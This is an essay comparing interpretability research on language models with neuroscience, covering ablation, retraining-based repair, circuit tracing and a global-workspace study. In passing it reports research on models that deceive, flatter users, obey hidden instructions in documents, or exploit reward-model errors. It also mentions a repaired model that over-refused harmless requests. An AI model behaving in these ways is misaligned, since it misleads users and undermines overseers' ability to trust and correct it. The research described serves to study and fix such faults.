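Language models, like brains, can compensate for damage, which complicates ablation as it does lesion studies. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a language model as it recalled facts, and found that later layers changed their output to partly make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads that copy the name into the answer in the "Mary and John" circuit, backup heads took over.

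Measuring a component's contribution by removing it can give too low a figure if a later component compensates. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 4, of which component A supplies 3 and the rest of the model supplies 1. If nothing else changed, removing A would leave 1. But if a later component then supplies an extra 2, the preference falls only to 3. An investigator who compares the model before and after the removal would credit A with 1, although it supplied 3 in the intact model.

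She can recover the 3 by holding the later components at their original activity while she removes A. Both results are correct, but the first measures how much the model loses without A, and the second measures what A contributes in the intact model. So a claim that A is "necessary" is incomplete until she says what she holds fixed. Joshi and colleagues make the more general point that saying what would have happened without a component requires a model of what else would have changed.

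The opposite experiment is to restore a component in a run where the answer is wrong. If this corrects the answer, the component is sufficient in those conditions, though it may still be unnecessary, like the counting pair in the four-unit network. Huang and Wang applied both tests to the same examples.

They again showed Qwen3-VL-8B a flag, and this time asked for the country's capital. They kept only cases in which the model answered correctly with the flag and incorrectly with a plain grey image. To test whether the activity along the directions that represent the country was necessary, they ran the model on the flag but replaced that activity with activity from the grey image. To test whether it was sufficient, they ran the model on the grey image and inserted that activity from the flag.

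With the largest set of directions, inserting the country activity recovered about 85% of the answers. The same components were both sufficient and necessary in only 15% of cases, so the model could also produce more than four in five of the recovered answers without them. A researcher might conclude from the restoration test alone that she had found the route from flag to capital, or from the removal test alone that the country hardly mattered.

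Huang and Wang suggest that other components also support the original answers. The model might associate some flags with capitals directly. It might also hold information about the country outside the directions they chose, in which case their set was incomplete. The two tests cannot distinguish these possibilities.

These percentages come from one model and one question, but the researchers also tested nine models from three families, using a somewhat smaller set of directions. In every family, the larger the model, the less often the country components were necessary. Sufficiency rose with size in two families and fell in the third. If the same is true of other tasks, removing a component will become less informative as models grow, even if researchers have correctly identified what it does.

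Joshi and colleagues looked for this kind of gap between evidence and conclusion in 50 interpretability papers. About half of the 186 claims they examined used wording that could be read as stronger than the experiment supported. They caution that interpreting verbs such as "encodes" involves judgement, and that such wording does not make the papers' findings unreliable.

### Repair without an explanation

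Retraining can work even if nobody knows how a fault arises. Chen and colleagues' ten faults included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small open model and tried them out, with about half an hour of training for each. They scored a method on several benchmarks by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

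share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 50%. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. More than half used ordinary training on examples of good answers, and 28% trained the model to prefer one answer to another. About a quarter used steering in some way.

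At least two of the winning methods drew on ideas about what happens inside a model. One was the steered copy used against sycophancy. The other, used against deception, trained only the attention layers because earlier research had located factual knowledge in the feed-forward layers. The agent reasoned that the model had the correct information but reported something else under pressure, so training should change what the model reported without changing that information.

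This proposed mechanism may be right, and some evidence from inside the model supports it. A human researcher who proposed a repair for the same model cited an experiment in which copying activity from a run without pressure into a run with pressure raised the model's resistance from 49% to 86%. But the success of the training does not test the proposal. A test would be to train the feed-forward layers as well and see whether the model lost facts or was repaired less well. Hase and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume the outcome.

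In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The agent could only write training data, and the repair did not involve examining the model's internals. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had a set of roughly 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, that brought the model's score to 65%. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

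The score came from Petri, an automated audit that runs conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agent had also used Petri to choose its best attempt, so the result shows a large change in the behaviours Petri measures but provides little evidence about any others.

Repairs of this kind can easily improve a test score without fixing the fault. When the agents worked on hidden instructions with only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Using several benchmarks helped, but did not remove the problem. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks, but the score in conversations with Petri fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7, on a scale where 1 is safest.

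A repair can also cause a new fault. In a larger experiment on a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a combined measure of safety, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored 21.6. A model that refused every request would also score well on a measure like this.

### What a successful repair proves

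A repair is better evidence that someone understands a mechanism when it follows from an explanation they gave in advance. The agents scored roughly 150 methods for each fault and reported the best. Success after that many attempts is closer to swapping parts until the radio plays. A researcher has much stronger evidence if they say which component to change, what will change with it and what will stay the same, and are right on the first attempt.

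Few of the repairs above meet that standard. Huang and Wang's swap of one country for another comes close, because their account predicts changes in the capital, the currency and the telephone code, and some of those predictions failed. Guo and colleagues' edits are also good evidence, because the advantage came from choosing components by their role. By contrast, steering away from sycophancy required only a direction that changed the output.

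A failed repair is harder to interpret, because other components may have compensated or the change may work better elsewhere. Repair is therefore a better test of an account that predicts the repair will succeed than of one that only identifies where something happens.

A reliable repair is valuable to the model's users whether or not anyone can explain it, as venetoclax is to a patient. An explanation would give them a reason to expect the repair to hold in situations nobody has tested. Without one, they have to rely on the tests, which may cover only a narrow range of situations. The method that worked on one benchmark for hidden instructions failed on two others.

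## How interpretability researchers have answered the critique

Most of what interpretability researchers have written about biology does not reply directly to Lazebnik or to Jonas and Kording. Hu and colleagues, for example, take many lessons from neuroscience but cite neither paper. This work is still relevant to the two critiques because it addresses the same problem of how to use measurements of a system to explain how it works.

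### Better access

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, listed the advantages of studying artificial networks in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can read and change every weight, and record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise. They can all study the same network, whereas neuroscientists soon lose access to the neurons they record. Many image networks also reuse the same weights across the picture, so one such network has only about 1,000 distinct units for early vision, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. Researchers can also start with an image of random noise and adjust it until a chosen unit responds strongly. Everything in the resulting image is there because it increased the unit's activity.

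Jonas and Kording had most of this access to their chip and still could not explain it, so access alone does not answer their critique. The main kind of access they lacked was control over inputs, since they ran whole games and did not choose the signals that small groups of transistors received. But better inputs help most when an investigator has competing explanations to test, and Olah concedes that researchers don't know the range of functions a unit might perform.

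### Studying networks as organisms

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying a neural network as biologists study an organism, with researchers making falsifiable claims about small parts of the network. For instance, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The paper compared its claims about features and circuits with the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

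Their best example is a family of units in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit seems to detect curves at a particular angle. Some of the evidence came from classic visual neuroscience methods, such as finding the images that excite a unit and rotating them to see when the unit stops responding. This evidence alone would be no better than the tuning curves that made transistors look sensitive to brightness.

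Olah and colleagues also examined the weights. They found that a curve detector has positive connections from earlier detectors of similar angles, arranged along the path of the curve, and negative connections from detectors of opposing angles. They set all the weights by hand to follow this account, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the originals. Later researchers built a larger section by hand and put it into the network itself. This meets the standard of replacing a part with a substitute, which no method Jonas and Kording tried on the chip came close to meeting.

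The success covers only a small part of one network. Even there, Olah and colleagues could not explain many of the weaker connections. Other units in InceptionV1, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, are much harder to study. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight could stand for 25 different relationships.

In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note he labels speculative, Olah compares the field to "early descriptive research like the early anatomists". He accepts that the field does not yet have all its organising principles. He nearly concedes Lazebnik's charge, but he treats description as a stage that a science passes through. The research on cell death partly supports him, because the equations depended on the parts list but also needed rates and amounts.

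Description should therefore lead to something more general, and Olah's candidate is the circuit motif, a pattern of connections that recurs in many places. Biologists already use motifs to study networks of genes. Olah reports that one motif can simplify circuits in early vision by a factor of up to 50. Five years later, the field still lacked the theory he hoped for. In the talk *Interpretability*, Batson (2026), another Anthropic researcher, said that nobody has a strong theory of how data, model and training produce the structures researchers find. He described a path from "artisanal analysis" towards a science.

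Olah draws on software as well as biology. His informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, the numeric code that software produces from a programmer's text so that a computer can run it. The weights correspond to the program and the network's architecture to the processor that runs it. On this comparison, researchers who study weights are examining the equivalent of the games' instructions, which Jonas and Kording did not analyse in the chip experiment. However, a trained network, unlike a compiled program, has no original text that someone wrote and understood.

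Olah made his case to neuroscientists in 2026, in a keynote by video link to Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference in Lisbon. He asked the organisers not to post the talk, but a neuroscientist in the audience described it in the blog essay *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to this account, Olah asked the audience to help explain language models, arguing that these models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers cannot understand them, they probably cannot understand brains either. Jonas and Kording had said much the same about the chip. This is a reason for neuroscientists to be interested in language models, but it doesn't suggest that they will succeed in explaining them.

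The talk seems to have gone badly, and an openly hostile question drew applause. The essayist suggests that scientists interested in intelligence in general have mostly moved to AI, while those who want to understand animals have stayed. The essayist also groups the chatbot with the radio and the microprocessor, and answers "Maybe?" to whether a neuroscientist can understand a chatbot.

### What a partial account is worth

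In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's most ambitious attempt at such a biology, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They first trained a replacement network in which 30 million features stand in for the units of the model's feed-forward layers. For each prompt, they traced how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then discarded those that contributed little. Finally, they manually grouped features with related meanings and tested the resulting diagram by suppressing those groups in the original model.

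The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes interpretability as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems. A connectome, or wiring map, shows which parts could affect each other, whereas Lindsey's diagrams trace what contributed to one particular answer. This difference is useful because a part's influence can change from moment to moment, as Wang and Kording found on the chip.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

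A successful case can still settle a question about what a model is able to do. The researchers asked the model to continue a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". The same kind of intervention at other positions had no effect.

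One such result is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead. It doesn't show how often they plan, and the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Krakauer and colleagues advised neuroscientists to begin with a theory. Here the researchers began with a reasonable one and found through an open-ended search that it was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues argue that guessing the right hypothesis will become harder as models improve, so researchers will need such searches more. They admit that they did not record their guesses in advance, so their surprise is a subjective judgement.

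A partial account can also show that similar habits have different causes. The researchers examined the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in its reward model. A feature for those errors was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. When the model added an unrequested verse about its own poem, suppressing the group of features for those errors cut the probability of the verse from about 48% to 12%. Its habit of suggesting chocolate came mostly from a separate route that linked recipes directly to chocolate. An auditor who saw only the answers could have attributed both habits to the hidden objective of exploiting the errors.

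For ruling out a fault, a partial account is worth much less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and that the method would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. These figures are illustrative, because success on a quarter of prompts is not the same as finding a quarter of faults. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists becomes

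(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077.

The search has reduced the risk only from 10% to about 8%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that a failure to find problems would be only very modest evidence of safety.

### Stricter rules for one circuit

Some researchers accept that the field draws conclusions too freely and have proposed rules for drawing them better. In 2024, Vilas and colleagues argued that cognitive neuroscience had already struggled with the criticisms now aimed at interpretability, and that its lessons could help researchers explain AI systems. In the same year, He and colleagues argued for analysing brains and networks at several levels, with different tools for each. Hu and colleagues think researchers still lack a general way to get from a particular result to a claim about a mechanism.

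Hu and colleagues propose asking which parts explain the behaviour, whether the network uses the information found in them, what operation each part performs, how the operations fit together and what stays the same in other conditions. The answers all depend on how researchers took their measurements. Hu and colleagues do not discuss Lindsey's circuits in detail, but one of those circuits is a good test of their proposal.

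Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In Lindsey's diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin".

The diagram describes the replacement network, which reproduces the model imperfectly. The network copies its attention patterns from the model, so the diagram doesn't show how the model selects which earlier words to draw information from.

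These groups of features may also not be the right parts. One Texas feature responds mainly to law and government in the state, so another replacement network might have divided Texas differently. Lindsey and colleagues chose their groups before measuring the effects of suppression, so they could not pick groups to fit the results. Training a second replacement network would show whether the same two steps appear again.

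There is good evidence that the model uses this information. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the features that favour naming a capital barely changed, and the model's answers became the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, its answers were no longer capitals. The changes in the answers are the strongest evidence, because the suppression technique guarantees that some features will respond as the diagram predicts.

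To find out what the Texas features do, the researchers replaced them with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. If the Texas features supply the state whose capital the model looks up, this swap should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. This result is much stronger evidence than a lesion would provide, because a lesion would show only that the answer goes wrong.

The Texas features have direct links to "Austin" as well as indirect ones, so the California features might instead favour "Sacramento" whatever the question. A further experiment could test this by making the same swap in a question about the state's largest city. The answer should be "Los Angeles" if the features supply the state, but the wrong answer, "Sacramento", should become more likely if they simply favour that word.

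Researchers know less about how the circuit is organised than about its parts. Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct route from Dallas to "Austin". To learn how much each route contributes, a researcher could suppress the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their original activity, then suppress the Texas features and leave the Dallas features alone. If the model still produced "Austin" after both interventions, either route would be enough. If it did so only after the first, the direct route would be too weak to produce the answer by itself.

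The same steps appeared for Oakland, and swapping in other places also changed the answer, although places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention. It is not known whether other models answer the same way. Even with these gaps, the account identifies an operation and correctly predicts the result of a new intervention, which none of the analyses in the chip experiment did.

### Judging methods by their usefulness

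In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse engineer networks as completely as possible. It began judging methods by how much they help with practical problems compared with simpler alternatives. It had already made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This standard makes failure easy to see. Researchers can test whether a probe catches new kinds of harmful request, whereas an investigator could not tell from the chip's tuning curves that they were misleading. But Jonas and Kording asked whether a set of methods leads to understanding, and this standard tests whether a method is useful, which it can be without leading to understanding.

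The two questions are harder to keep apart when researchers cannot score a tool on the problem they care about. Nobody has a reliable list of the times an advanced model has deceived its users, so researchers test their tools on substitutes, such as models with planted faults. As with repairs, knowing the mechanism would give them a reason to expect that a tool that works on the substitute will also work on the real problem.

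### Networks built to be explained

Researchers at OpenAI took a different approach in 2025 by training small transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. On simple programming tasks, they could then isolate circuits small enough for a person to follow.

One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit in the network detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string, where the model uses it. This explains what each part does and how the parts work together, as mechanistic understanding requires.

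Two earlier findings suggest why sparse connections help. Olah had noted that biologists' methods for finding motifs assume sparse networks, and ordinary neural networks are not sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues found that a list of connections predicted the activity of artificial networks much better when the networks had few connections.

Sparse networks need far more computing power to train than ordinary networks of the same ability, and the OpenAI networks were much less capable than leading models. A circuit in a sparse network doesn't show how an ordinary network performs the same task, because networks can give identical answers by different methods, as the exclusive-or networks in an earlier section did, and sparse training may favour one method over another. The OpenAI work is therefore good evidence that people can understand some trained networks, but weaker evidence that they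 can understand the networks in common use.

Redesigning the network this way also makes it more like ordinary electronics, where each part has a limited job. AI developers can do this if they accept the drawbacks, whereas Lazebnik's biologists had no such way to redesign the cell.

### Should researchers give up on mechanisms?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott largely sided with the critics in a 2025 essay that called the search for mechanisms misguided. They argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that a large AI model may be too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could grasp. They recommended starting with how a model represents broad concepts and using those representations to control its behaviour.

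Lindsey and colleagues had already given this view some support. They wrote that describing the model's mechanisms faithfully seems to require an overwhelmingly large diagram, and that there is almost always more to a mechanism than the story they tell about it.

But even when a system is too large to explain in full, people may be able to explain parts of it. A person can understand how the cash register carries a digit without a list of every gear tooth. Researchers have to find out for each behaviour whether a simpler description exists. Hu and colleagues similarly ask researchers to treat the choice of parts as a hypothesis. A circuit's algorithm can stay the same when its components change, so an explanation could fail at the level of single components and succeed at a higher level.

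Top-down methods do not solve the critics' problem either, since successful steering does not identify a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. Simple tools can test an existing hypothesis, and open-ended tracing can suggest new ones.

### A concept borrowed from neuroscience

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where many processors can use it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something with the same functions as this workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

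They began with the fact that people can report what they are conscious of. For each layer, they measured how a small change in its activity h would change the activity in the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h).

They then used the model's own output weights, W, to turn the result into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

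W × J × h.

The highest-scoring words are the ones that the model's current activity generally makes it more likely to say. Averaging across prompts matters because, on a single prompt, a pattern might lead to a word only because of the context. The researchers call combinations of a few of these word directions the J-space.

The researchers selected these directions for their effect on words, so the model's ability to report their contents is unsurprising. The important question is whether the directions also have the other functions of a workspace. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a discussion of the evidence by the scientists who proposed the neuronal version of the workspace theory of the brain.

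In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French". That result alone could mean that the intervention had only made the model more likely to say "French". But the intervention also changed its answer from "Hola" to "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello", and from "Peseta" to "Franc" when asked for the currency before the euro, so the same information affects several tasks. When the model continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so it must have another source of information about the language for that task.

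In another experiment, the researchers removed the most active contents of the J-space. The model kept most of its basic abilities but did worse on tasks that need flexible reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in conversations without interruptions. Most of this improvement disappeared when they removed the new contents from the J-space.

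Other parts of the comparison have weaker support.

| Feature of the human workspace | Evidence in the language model |
|---|---|
| People can report its contents | The method selects for this |
| Many processes use the same contents | Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed several kinds of answer |
| Routine processing continues without it | The model kept writing in Spanish after the swap |
| It holds only a few items | About 25 words at once, perhaps expressing about six ideas |
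| Contents enter suddenly and completely | Later layers settle on one reading of an ambiguous input |
| Feedback between brain regions sustains it | Largely absent, because activity passes through the layers in one direction |

The evidence in the second and third rows comes from interventions, while the evidence on capacity and sudden entry comes mainly from recordings. The resemblance in the last row does not hold. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer also has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate input processors.

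The theory predicted that contents selected for being reportable would also serve other tasks, and that routine processing would go on without them. Either prediction could have failed. Jonas and Kording hoped theory would help in this way. The result identifies a shared store, as an investigator might identify the chip's registers before discovering the adder, but it does not show what operations the model performs on the store's contents or how its circuits write and read them.

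The result also doesn't establish that the model is conscious. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, but they helped create the theory it appears to support, and Anthropic invited their comments. In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, reports a partial replication on a different model.

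Dehaene and Naccache also propose a stricter test. When a faint image reaches a person's awareness, strong activity suddenly spreads through the brain; otherwise, the image fades. Researchers could show a model the same image at gradually increasing contrast. If the comparison with people holds, activity in early layers should rise steadily, while the J-space should switch on abruptly at some threshold.
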